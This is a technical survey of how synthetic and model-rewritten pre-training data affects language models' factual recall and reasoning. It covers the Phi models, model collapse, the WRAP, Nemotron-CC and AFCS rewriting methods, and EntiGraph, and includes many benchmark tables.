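The first model, phi-1, writes Python code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that most public code teaches little because it is boilerplate or depends on other files. They kept about 6 billion tokens of the most instructive code and added just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5. The pre-trained model, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 29% of HumanEval, a test of short Python functions. Fine-tuning on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5, raised this to 50.6%. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 33.6%.

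Varied text was hard to get because a model given the same request many times writes much the same textbook each time. Language models "tend to follow the most probable or common paths", as Gunasekar and colleagues put it. The researchers therefore varied the topic and intended reader of each textbook and the function name in each exercise. This spreads the generated text over more subjects but gives the generator no new information.

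Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, applied the method to common sense and general knowledge. For phi-1.5 they generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text from a list of 20,000 topics, with samples of web text in the prompts for variety. The only training text not written by a model was 6 billion tokens of code from phi-1's training set. For comparison, they trained two models of the same size, one on filtered web text and code, and one on about 40% web text, 40% synthetic text and 20% code.

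| Test | Web text and code | Synthetic text and code (phi-1.5) | Mixture | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | under 3% | 40.2% | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 30.9% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 45.3% |
| HellaSwag (likely next sentence) | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 57.1% |

The synthetic text greatly improved results in mathematics, where phi-1.5 solved problems by writing code. It made no difference on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues describe as relying more on "memorized knowledge" than the other common-sense tests. The larger Llama 2 stayed 8 to 10 points ahead of phi-1.5 on both HellaSwag and MMLU. None of these benchmarks is a closed-book test of obscure facts, so the results only hint at what phi-1.5 was missing.

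### The Phi-4 recipe

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens, including 50 types of synthetic data. Each type started from seeds, such as passages from web pages and books, or questions from forums. A model answered each question several times, and the team dropped questions on which all the answers agreed (too easy) or none did (too hard or unclear). Models then turned the seeds into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks, and criticised and revised their own drafts.

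Much of this data is therefore grounded in the sense that the generator was given a passage. But the team picked passages partly for their reasoning, and an exercise need not keep a passage's names and dates. In one printed example, the passage concerns two genes, OXTR and BDNF, and the effects of stress, but neither of the first two drafts of the exercise names the genes. The reviewing model marked the first draft down for requiring too little knowledge from outside the passage, and the second draft added the hormone cortisol. This kind of revision makes the text depend less on its source and more on the generator's memory.

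| Source | Share of training tokens | Distinct tokens | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web text | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, academic papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The main argument for using so much synthetic text concerns reasoning. A person's written solution to a mathematics problem may open with the answer, which no model could predict at that point, whereas a generated solution presents its steps in an order that a model can follow. Abdin and colleagues also argue that if a fact appears only on web forums, a model will give it a low probability in a chat reply, so rewriting the fact in the style of a chat should make it easier to recall.

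### Without the web

To test how far synthetic text could go, the Phi-4 team trained two 13-billion-parameter models with no original web text. They trained one on only the synthetic data, repeated more than 20 times, and the other on equal shares of synthetic data and web rewrites. The table gives both models' scores relative to phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter predecessor trained on both web and synthetic text.

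| Test | Synthetic only | Synthetic and web rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| HumanEval | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| TriviaQA | −14.8 | −7.7 |

Going by the size trend in the previous section, having 13 billion parameters instead of 14 billion would account for only about half a point of the 14.8-point loss on TriviaQA. The synthetic data may have left facts out, and it also contained far less distinct text than the web. This comparison can't separate those two possible causes.

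In a further test, the team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each and varied what made up three-quarters of the data. On TriviaQA, filling that part with synthetic text alone scored 3.0 points lower than the final mixture, and combining synthetic text with rewrites scored 3.7 lower. Combining synthetic text with filtered web text scored 6.9 higher. The rewrites did not help here, so their benefit in the larger models may have come partly from reducing the heavy repetition of the synthetic data. TriviaQA was the only test that clearly favoured web text, but the team still included web text in the final mixture to help with knowledge. At the end of pre-training, Phi-4 was 0.7 points below phi-3-medium on TriviaQA and 8.9 above it on MATH.

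After post-training, Phi-4 scored 56.1 on GPQA's science questions, ahead of its teacher GPT-4o at 50.6. On SimpleQA, its F-score was 3.0, compared with 39.4 for GPT-4o and, among other 14-billion-parameter models, 7.6 for Phi-3 and 5.4 for Qwen 2.5. Abdin and colleagues attribute Phi-4's invented facts to its size and its low F-score to their post-training. They ran Phi-4 several times on trivia questions and trained it to decline those it usually got wrong. The F-score rewards guessing, so this training lowered it even though it made the model's answers more trustworthy.

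Both explanations are reasonable. The base model scored higher than the Qwen model, so refusals probably explain why Phi-4 ranks behind models of its own size, and much of the gap to GPT-4o would exist whatever the training text. The TriviaQA comparison is better evidence for the effect of synthetic data, because it compares models of nearly the same size before any training in refusal. Teaching Phi-4 to reason at length did not remove the problem. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) still lists plausible but inaccurate information among the model's limitations.

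### Counting a common fact and a rare one

The famous and the obscure painter from the worked example on document counts show why text that a model writes from memory loses rare facts. Suppose the model in that example writes a corpus of 2 trillion tokens from memory and mentions each painter's birth year as often as its own training text did. For each painter, the expected number of correct statements of the birth year is the number of mentions times the chance that each is right.

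| | Famous painter | Obscure painter |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the birth year in 2 trillion generated tokens | 5,000 | 5 |
| Chance that a mention is right | 80% | 1% |
| Expected correct mentions | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| Expected correct mentions in 20 billion tokens, the amount generated for phi-1.5 | 40 | 0.0005 |

The original corpus gave the famous painter's correct birth year 1,000 times as often as the obscure painter's, and the generated corpus gives it 80,000 times as often. A second model trained on the generated corpus would see the famous painter's birth year often enough to learn it. It would see about five birth years for the obscure painter, probably all wrong, and the generator would have to write 20 such corpora, on average, to include the right year once. A stronger generator would get more obscure facts right. If it gave the obscure painter's year a probability of 50%, two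 or three of the five mentions would be correct. Even a weak generator could write a hundred mostly correct statements if its prompt included a single source document.

A generator also brings up obscure subjects less often than its corpus did. When Li asked GPT-5 to write questions for the test described in the previous section, the prompts specified how obscure the facts should be and rotated through regions and subjects. About 82% of the questions still fell into the two easiest tiers, which models of half a billion and 7 billion parameters can answer.

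Li concludes that a model cannot reliably write questions beyond its own "knowledge horizon". That is true, but it probably doesn't explain the 82%, because GPT-5 knows far more than a 7-billion-parameter model. It had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. A likelier reason is that a general request produces familiar material, while an obscure fact needs a specific cue. Phi-1.5's 20,000 topics were cues of this kind, but they were few compared with the 6.7 million subjects that have a Wikipedia article.

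### Model collapse

If each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's text, the losses compound. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement, and repeated the cycle. The rarer content of the original text disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

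Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers add generated text to the original data and do not throw the original away. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that the test error after n generations grows in proportion to n if new data replaces old. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

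and the sum in brackets never exceeds about 1.64. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

The reply is convincing for overall quality, but generated text is still not a source of rare facts. Suppose a developer adds the 2 trillion generated tokens in the painter example to the original 2 trillion. The combined data contains five correct statements of the obscure painter's birth year, from the original text, and about five wrong ones, from the generator. The correct ones are also twice as far apart in training. The model can still learn the fact from the original data, but the generated data makes it somewhat harder.

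Phi-4's losses can be explained without repeated cycles of training on model-written text. The process ran only once, and the main teacher, GPT-4o, was a much more knowledgeable model. One round is enough to lose a fact that the teacher never learned or left out of its text.

### The gpt-oss models

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open mixture-of-experts models, with 117 and 21 billion parameters, that resemble the Phi models in being strong at mathematics and weak at recalling facts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they scored 92.5% and 91.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition without tools. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, they answered 16.8% and 6.7% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o4-mini answered 23.4%. The larger model has nearly six times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its advantage was large only on SimpleQA.

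OpenAI attributes the low factual scores to size, since smaller models know less about the world. Some outside commentators have suggested another cause, that OpenAI pre-trained the models largely on synthetic text, as Microsoft did with Phi. They infer this from how the models behave. OpenAI describes the pre-training data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and does not mention synthetic data.

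The scores alone don't require that explanation. The Phi-4 report gives SimpleQA F-scores of 5.4 for Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, 10.2 for the 72-billion-parameter version and 20.9 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. An F-score is never lower than plain accuracy, so both gpt-oss models fall within the range expected for their total size. They can also reason before answering, which tends to raise such scores and could hide a modest shortfall.

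### Opposite recipes in 2026

Another part of Microsoft has since gone back to human writing. According to *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI pre-trained a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text and code. It used no text from language models in this stage and tried to filter AI-generated pages out of its web data. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* lists synthetic data in post-training, and in pre-training only for tasks such as grading the quality of documents.

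The principle behind this is that a model's abilities should be "learned, not inherited". Microsoft AI argues that imitating another model builds ability quickly but makes a model harder to steer and less robust during long reinforcement learning. The stated reason concerns reinforcement learning, not better recall of facts.

The human writing in training data is also no longer mostly web pages. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, a news article, reports that code makes up more than half of the pre-training and mid-training data. In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), who leads pre-training at Arcee AI, put the share of web text at 15%, compared with roughly 85% for GPT-3. But 15% of 30 trillion tokens is 4.5 trillion, about 15 times GPT-3's whole training run, so rare facts could appear more often in the newer corpus despite the smaller share of web text.

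NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) takes the opposite approach. NVIDIA pre-trained this 550-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens chosen for diversity, then 5 trillion chosen for quality. Synthetic web text made up 33% of the first phase and 26% of the second. Questions, answers and other examples in the style of fine-tuning data made up a further 15% and 17%, so the model trained on them from the start. Singh argues that such examples prepare a model for the reasoning and tool use it needs in later reinforcement learning.

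NVIDIA also tested synthetic data made specifically to teach facts. It extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn each statement, along with its original context, into a question and answer. It mixed these into the last 100 billion tokens of a pre-training run for a smaller Nemotron model. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA rose from 40.2% to 50.2%.

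That large gain from a late addition supports the view that exposure matters more than when it happens. The added data is also grounded, unlike phi-1's textbooks. Two features of the test probably inflate the result. Many SimpleQA answers come from Wikipedia, the same source as the training questions, and Davidson and colleagues showed that models can recognise a fact well before they can state it.

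This evidence doesn't show whether Microsoft AI or NVIDIA has the better recipe for teaching a model facts, because the two models differ in size, architecture and nearly everything else in their data.

### Pre-training with no data at all

A generator could also start with no knowledge. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, began with two small networks with random weights. One, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation. The other, the learner, trains by next-token prediction on the bytes the programs output.

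Reinforcement learning steers the generator towards useful programs. Rewarding it for output that is hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are as hard to predict as anything and teach nothing. The reward for an output y is instead

r = |⟨∇L(y; θ), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ)⟩|

Here θ is the learner's current weights, θ_past is its weights halfway through the training so far, and ∇L is the gradient, which shows how the weights should change to predict y better. P rescales each weight's contribution as the training algorithm does. The reward is high when learning from y would move the weights further in the direction they have been moving. It is close to zero for output the learner has mastered, and low for noise, whose gradients point in unrelated directions.

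The learner never trained on natural data, yet its predictions of web text, images, speech and music improved steadily as the team spent more computing power. The loss followed

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation and E a floor that the curve approaches. Choosing programs at random worked much less well. The team did use the learner's loss on web text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate, so a little information about natural data leaked in.

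Cowsik and colleagues think the learner picks up general patterns such as copying, recursion and nesting, as opposed to "contingent information", which includes the particular facts in any one dataset. Kalai and Vempala drew the same distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. This limits the method, because however many sequences a program generates, nothing in them connects the name Mohammed Racim with 1896.

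## Rewriting the original text: what is kept and what is lost

A generator that has a web page in its prompt can copy facts it did not learn in training, so a rewritten page could in principle contain every fact in the original, in more varied wording. In practice, the generator omits some facts.

### From WRAP to BeyondWeb

Developers usually rewrite web pages in bulk with a few fixed prompts. WRAP, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses four. An existing chat model paraphrases a passage in a given style, such as that of Wikipedia or a question-and-answer format. A new model then trains on a mixture of paraphrases and original pages. Maini and colleagues reported that this model reached the same loss in about a third as many training steps as one trained only on original pages.

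According to *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset holds 6.3 trillion tokens of English web text, including 1.9 trillion written by language models. NVIDIA used five prompts to turn web pages into question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions, Wikipedia-style paraphrases, lists of key information, and textbook-like passages built from each page's factual content. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens from the high-quality part of the dataset scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM, a corpus of filtered web pages. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu suggests that varied rewording is a likely reason for the dataset's quality, as one would expect from the biography experiments. But NVIDIA also selected its pages with its own classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

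BeyondWeb, which the company DatologyAI published in 2025, includes prompts for summarising a page or continuing it in the same style. In a continuation, the page supplies the topic and style, but any new fact has to come from what the generator learned in training.

*RePro* reports that the standard method, in which a very large model rewrites low-quality pages, often produces text that departs from what the original page said. It proposes using a small rewriting model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for both quality and faithfulness to the original.

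### Which prompts work best

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared the Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb prompts with others under the same conditions. For each prompt, a 1-billion-parameter model rewrote educational pages from FineWeb, a public web corpus. The team then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 10.5 billion tokens of the rewritten text mixed with the same amount of original pages, and averaged its scores on 12 tests. The prompts without a source in the table are the team's own, and REWIRE is an earlier method for improving poor web pages.

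| Prompt | What the generator writes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Math | A word problem with a worked solution | 15.31 |
| Table | A table of the key information, with one question about it | 14.83 |
| Diverse QA pairs (Nemotron-CC) | Questions of varied difficulty, with answers | 14.58 |
| FAQ | A list of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | Step-by-step instructions | 14.30 |
| Continue (BeyondWeb) | An extension of the page | 13.73 |
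| Guided rewrite (REWIRE) | An improved version, planned before writing | 13.72 |
| Distill (Nemotron-CC) | A condensed version | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia (Nemotron-CC) | A paraphrase in formal English | 13.14 |
| Knowledge list (Nemotron-CC) | A list of the key information | 13.11 |
| Summarize (BeyondWeb) | A summary | 13.01 |
| Extract knowledge (Nemotron-CC) | A textbook-like passage of facts | 11.81 |
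| None | Original educational pages only | 11.82 |

For every prompt but one, the rewritten text did better than the original pages. DCLM, a better corpus, scored 13.77 without rewriting, and only one of the older prompts clearly beat that.

The two prompts that sound most useful for teaching facts, "extract knowledge" and "knowledge list", rank near the bottom. However, the average score is a poor measure of how many facts a model has stored. Much of the table format's success came from a gain of 18.7 points over DCLM on SQuAD v2, which tests reading rather than memory. Of the 12 tests, only TriviaQA comes close to a closed-book test of particular facts.

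The finding that small generators are good enough has the same limitation. Rewrites by the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model led to a score of 15.31 and those by the 27-billion-parameter version to 14.76, a difference not much larger than the variation between repeated runs (0.16 to 0.49 points). The best generator, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote a complete solution to its own mathematics problems only 68% of the time, while Qwen 3 followed the format every time. Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's success to variety. Of 10,000 Qwen outputs, 7,619 began with "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. Varied text raises scores on these tests, but occasional errors such as a wrongly copied date would hardly affect them.

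### Why original text stays in the mix

Models trained only on rewritten text scored lower than models trained on a mixture of rewritten and original text. The gap was 2.0 points for tutorials, 1.3 for FAQs and 1.1 for tables. For mathematics problems it was 0.1, which is within the noise. Most of the gain from including the original pages came on three tests of everyday language and common sense: WinoGrande, PIQA and HellaSwag.

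Mixing in original text reduced this weakness but did not remove it. The model trained on half tables and half original text scored 7.7 on HellaSwag, compared with 9.3 for DCLM. The test draws on descriptions of ordinary situations, and a corpus of tables and FAQs contains few of those. Phi-1.5's synthetic textbooks gave it no advantage on HellaSwag either.

The exact share of synthetic text seems to matter little. Niklaus and colleagues varied it from 10% to 90% and beat DCLM throughout, with the best scores (about 16.8) between 60% and 80%. They note that this agrees with a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, in which rewritten text alone did not surpass natural text but mixing the two could speed up learning.

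Rewriting also made poor pages useful. The team took the FineWeb pages with the lowest ratings for educational value, had them rewritten as tutorials, and replaced half of the high-quality pages with the tutorials. The score rose from 11.8 to 13.0, while the poor pages in their original form scored 8.8. Filtering out such pages also discards any rare facts they contain.

### Counting the facts that survive

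Wang and colleagues at Tencent directly measured which facts are lost when text is rewritten, using their 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. Benchmark averages can't show this. Their unit is the atomic fact, the smallest statement that can be checked against a specific passage of the source, such as a sentence about a person, a table row or a single date.

Their method, atomic-fact-conditioned synthesis (AFCS), finds the facts before any rewriting starts:

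1. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model extracts facts from each article, with separate prompts for tables, lists, numbers and prose.
2. The same model checks each fact against the passage it came from and discards unsupported ones.
3. It then receives the fact with some surrounding text, and writes a summary, a paraphrase, a continuation that must include the fact, or a question whose answer is the fact's value.

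Only 35% of the 312.7 million extracted facts came from prose. Tables and infoboxes supplied 29%, numeric details 20% and lists 16%. The team checked 500 articles by hand and found that 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct and that the extractor had found 87.6% of the facts present. The separate prompts found 82.4% of the facts in lists and tables, while a single general prompt found only 48.7%. The table prompt also asks for facts in more than one direction, such as from actor to character and from character to actor, which should help with the reversal curse.

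To compare methods, Wang and colleagues also rewrote the same articles with the WRAP and Nemotron-CC prompts. For each method, another model, gpt-oss-120b, read everything generated from an article and judged whether particular facts were still there. A fact counted only if its exact value appeared and was clearly attached to the right subject. For example, "1987" did not count for "4 March 1987".

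| Share of facts that survive (%) | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts | 73.0 | 77.0 | 85.1 |
| Articles with 1–19 facts | 82.2 | 83.5 | 90.3 |
| Articles with 20–99 facts | 82.6 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Articles with 100 or more facts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 82.5 |
| Facts in lists and tables | 72.9 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| Secondary names | 73.4 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
| Exact dates | 72.5 | 78.1 | 80.8 |

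WRAP rewrites each passage in four styles, but more than a quarter of the sampled facts appeared in none of the four versions. If the sample is representative, about 84 million of the 312.7 million facts would be lost with WRAP, 72 million with Nemotron-CC and 47 million with AFCS.

The team inspected 200 missing facts and found three recurring kinds of loss. Generators dropped people, organisations and places that an article mentions only in passing. They wrote questions about an award in general but skipped the rows listing its winner for each year. They shortened full dates to years.

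The table suggests that the share of facts kept in rewriting depends more on how many facts an article has than on their type. WRAP kept 72.9% of the facts in lists and tables, almost exactly its average, and Nemotron-CC kept slightly more than its own average. Both lost a far larger share in articles with at least 100 facts. Fewer than 5% of articles have that many, but they probably hold a large share of all the facts, since the average article has 47 and the median article 18. Rows of award winners may make up so many of the missing facts simply because long articles contain many such rows.

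AFCS probably has an advantage in this test because the facts on the checklist have the same form as its own records. If its extractor also produced the checklist, the test left out everything the extractor had missed, and the true figure for AFCS would be lower than 85.1%. This advantage would not explain its wide lead on long articles.

### What the models learned

A model may not learn a fact even when the rewritten text keeps it. Wang and colleagues therefore continued the pre-training of two base models, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and another with 32 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. One control used the raw Wikipedia articles. The last column is for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article.

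| Model and added text | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none (base model) | 3.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 27.8 |
| 7B, raw Wikipedia | 3.9 | 4.9 | 25.2 | 28.3 |
| 7B, WRAP | 4.0 | 4.2 | 25.7 | 27.1 |
| 7B, Nemotron-CC | 4.0 | 4.2 | 26.4 | 27.4 |
| 7B, AFCS | 5.6 | 6.2 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| 32B, none (base model) | 5.9 | 5.8 | 29.2 | 34.5 |
| 32B, raw Wikipedia | 7.0 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 35.3 |
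| 32B, WRAP | 7.1 | 7.2 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| 32B, Nemotron-CC | 6.8 | 7.2 | 33.0 | 34.6 |
| 32B, AFCS | 9.1 | 9.1 | 37.2 | 35.4 |

On SimpleQA Verified, ordinary rewriting did no better than the raw articles. AFCS beat the raw articles by 1.3 points with the smaller model and 1.8 with the larger, or 13 and 18 questions out of 1,000. Its lead on PopQA was clearer, at 4.6 and 5.3 points, while WRAP and Nemotron-CC beat the raw articles by 0.5 to 1.2 points. On HotpotQA, the larger model did almost no better with AFCS than with the raw articles.

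Better coverage alone does not explain the lead of AFCS. It preserved 1.17 times as many facts as WRAP, but its gain over the 7-billion-parameter base model on PopQA was 2.5 times as large. Further runs with the smaller model, each on 20 billion tokens, show what else contributed:

| Training text | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| AFCS, all formats | 6.2 | 29.8 |
| AFCS, questions and answers only | 6.0 | 27.0 |
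| One question per fact | 5.6 | 25.7 |
| Half the facts, with more questions for each | 5.5 | 24.8 |
| Text written around chunks of an article | 4.8 | 27.4 |
| Text written around simple subject–relation–value triples | 4.3 | 25.1 |

Asking several questions about each fact worked better than asking one, but dropping half the facts to ask more questions about the other half made results worse. Adding other formats helped mainly on PopQA. Strict triples did badly, probably because many facts do not fit them. One extracted fact, for example, was that no evidence for a therapy appeared to have been published. EntiGraph, which the next section covers, barely improved on the base model here, scoring 23.5 on PopQA. Leaving out the check against the source made almost no difference, so a few wrong facts did little visible harm.

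AFCS also helped when it made up only a small part of the data. In a 100-billion-token mid-training run of the smaller model, general data alone barely changed the closed-book scores. Replacing 5 billion of those tokens with AFCS text raised PopQA from 23.2% to 26.1% and SimpleQA Verified from 4.0% to 4.7%. The average over 12 general tests rose by 1.1 points, mostly because of HellaSwag (up 6.3) and SQuAD v2 (up 4.4), while five tests got slightly worse. Niklaus and colleagues saw losses on HellaSwag, so this gain suggests that a small amount of grounded text need not make a model worse at ordinary language.

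### Who gains: obscure subjects

The next table sorts the PopQA questions by the page views of their subjects and shows how many points each method added to the base model's accuracy.

| Monthly page views | Questions | 7B: WRAP | 7B: Nemotron-CC | 7B: AFCS | 32B: WRAP | 32B: Nemotron-CC | 32B: AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 1,399 | +7.4 | +7.4 | +13.1 | +4.0 | +5.6 | +11.7 |
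| 100 to 1,000 | 5,791 | +3.1 | +3.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 | +3.6 | +10.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 4,259 | +2.4 | +4.1 | +6.5 | +4.1 | +4.4 | +7.8 |
| Over 10,000 | 2,807 | −1.9 | +0.5 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +2.6 | +1.4 |

Apart from one small gain with the larger model, AFCS helped only on subjects with fewer than 10,000 views a month. We would expect this from the document counts, since a few more statements matter most for subjects that the pre-training corpus rarely mentions. For subjects that Wikipedia already covered thoroughly, the choice of method made no consistent difference.

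However, the smaller base model answered more questions correctly about the least-known subjects (25.1%, top row) than about those in the second row (11.6%). The rarest group may contain more questions that are easy to guess, such as which country a village is in. If so, some of the 13-point gain could reflect better guessing about a kind of subject rather than knowledge of particular subjects.

### Why the scores stayed low

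After training on 20 billion tokens about Wikipedia, even the larger AFCS model answered only 9% of the SimpleQA Verified questions. The test partly explains the low score. Wang and colleagues found the relevant article in their corpus for 776 of the 1,000 questions, and an article that verifiably contained the answer for 555. A model that had memorised their entire copy of Wikipedia, and knew nothing else, would therefore score 55.5%. The larger AFCS model answered 91 questions correctly, so it got at most 16% of those 555 right.

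Most of the shortfall probably comes from the model seeing each fact too few times. Twenty billion tokens spread over 312.7 million facts is 64 tokens per fact. The corpus contains 142 million pieces of text, so more than half of the facts had no text of their own and appeared, if at all, in text about a neighbouring fact. A typical fact appeared a handful of times at best, well short of the dozens of exposures that Lu and Zhang's small models needed. The peak learning rate, about 0.00002, was also as low as in many fine-tuning runs.

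The models had learned more than their single answers showed. Given 64 attempts at each SimpleQA Verified question, the smaller model answered 37.5% of them correctly at least once after AFCS training, 34.5% after WRAP and 29.6% before any added training. Many of these correct answers must be lucky guesses, since 64 guesses at a year can cover much of a century. But luck should raise all three scores about equally, so the difference suggests that AFCS made many right answers more likely without making them the model's first choice.

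It is less clear how much of this was new knowledge. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the base models had already trained on Wikipedia, but the models probably had, because Wikipedia and copies of it are all over the web. If so, the raw-text control was trained on articles the base model had already seen, and AFCS may have worked partly by making stored facts easier to recall. A test on articles written after the base models' training data ended would separate this effect from learning new facts.

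The style of the training text could also affect the score. The extraction prompts request award winners by year, dates of appointments and exact small counts, and the question-writing prompt includes an instruction to ask for a month and year when the answer has both. SimpleQA questions cover much the same details. The ablations are some evidence against a style effect, since the version with text written around chunks of an article used the same generator and scored lower. But that version also had no prompt steering the generator to such details.

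Gains found in short training runs may not carry over to longer ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the developers looked for gaps in their corpus's coverage of facts, found web documents to fill them, and presented the same facts in varied forms. They had worked out the method in shorter runs of continued pre-training, but it did not deliver the expected gains in the new model's much longer pre-training, and they had to revise it.

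### Extracting text instead of rewriting it

A language model can also help to build a corpus without writing any of it. Web pages arrive as HTML, full of menus and footers. Developers normally extract the text with simple rules and then use classifiers to discard poor pages. *ReScraper* (2026) replaces both steps with one small language model. The model first lists the lines to remove, such as navigation, and then keeps the remaining text unchanged, removes more of it, deletes the page or rewrites it. Unless it rewrites the page, it can only remove lines or strings, so the remaining text keeps its original wording. The model can still lose facts this way, for example by mistaking an award table for a menu, but it cannot change a date from 1896 to 1898.

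Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, tested a similar idea on a larger scale. A language model reads a written description of useful training data and either turns a page's HTML into training text or discards the page. From the same pool of web pages, this produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as the DCLM method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC. Models with 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters trained on this text had up to 12.9% lower loss on test text, measured in bits per byte, than models trained on those two corpora.

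The language model writes the output itself, so this design does not guarantee the original wording. To process the whole web, Liang replaced that model with three much smaller ones, the largest with 68 million parameters. Models that small would be poor at paraphrasing, so they probably do little more than select text. Training on their output still lowered the loss by a further 5.3 to 9.1% for the two larger models, so careful selection may account for much of the benefit. However, bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text in general, not whether it can recall a particular fact.

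Extraction and rewriting add exposures to rare facts in different ways. Suppose three web pages state an obscure painter's birth year and the usual filters keep only one of them. Better extraction would recover the other two, giving three statements. Rewriting the one surviving page in four styles would also give three on average, counting the original, if each rewrite kept the year half the time. Doing both would give nine on average, three of them in the original words.

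## Teaching a model a small set of documents

A company manual or a new collection of stories may state each fact only once, and those facts may appear nowhere else. Continued pre-training works with tens of billions of tokens of medical or legal text, but it teaches a model little from a few books. Repeating the books doesn't solve this problem, as the invented biographies showed, so researchers have a language model write a large amount of varied text about the documents and train on that text.

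### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tested this on QuALITY, a reading test that comes with 265 articles and short books, including science fiction and journalism. These add up to 1.3 million tokens, about 10,000 times fewer than the smallest corpus in the earlier work on continued pre-training that they surveyed. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

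1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a document and lists its main entities, which can be people, things or ideas. For an article about American dentistry, the list includes fluoride, enamel and checkups.
2. GPT-4 Turbo receives the document again with two or three of these entities, and writes about how they relate to each other in that document.

A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs, so the generator gets 435 different prompts about the same few pages. These prompts produce more varied text than repeated requests for a paraphrase. The method generated 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token of the source. Yang and colleagues then continued pre-training Llama 3 8B for two passes through this text, mixed with some general text to limit forgetting.

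The model answered 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions, each of which named the article and its author. The Llama models in the last column received passages found by a search system, and the GPT models received the whole article.

| Model | Accuracy from memory (%) | Accuracy with the documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.49 | 60.35 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the raw documents | 38.15 | not tested |
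| Llama 3 8B, trained on EntiGraph text | 56.22 | 62.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.81 | 72.60 |
| GPT-4 | 51.30 | 86.09 |

Training on the raw documents made the model slightly worse, perhaps because such a narrow range of text harmed its general command of English. Training on EntiGraph text raised accuracy by 16.7 points, putting the model above GPT-4's score from memory. The team also tried paraphrasing the documents repeatedly with three prompts, but stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was rising much more slowly than with EntiGraph.

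A multiple-choice score may overstate what a model can say unprompted, so Yang and colleagues also gave their model some instruction tuning and had it summarise articles from only the title and author. When they asked for longer summaries, the EntiGraph model added more of the article's main points and only a few more false claims, while the model trained on raw documents added mostly false claims.

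To test whether the gain came from GPT-4 Turbo's own knowledge, the team had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model write 334 million tokens in the same way. Accuracy was lower throughout than with GPT-4 Turbo's text, but it rose at the same rate and ended above GPT-4's 51.30%. The improvement therefore came mostly from the documents.

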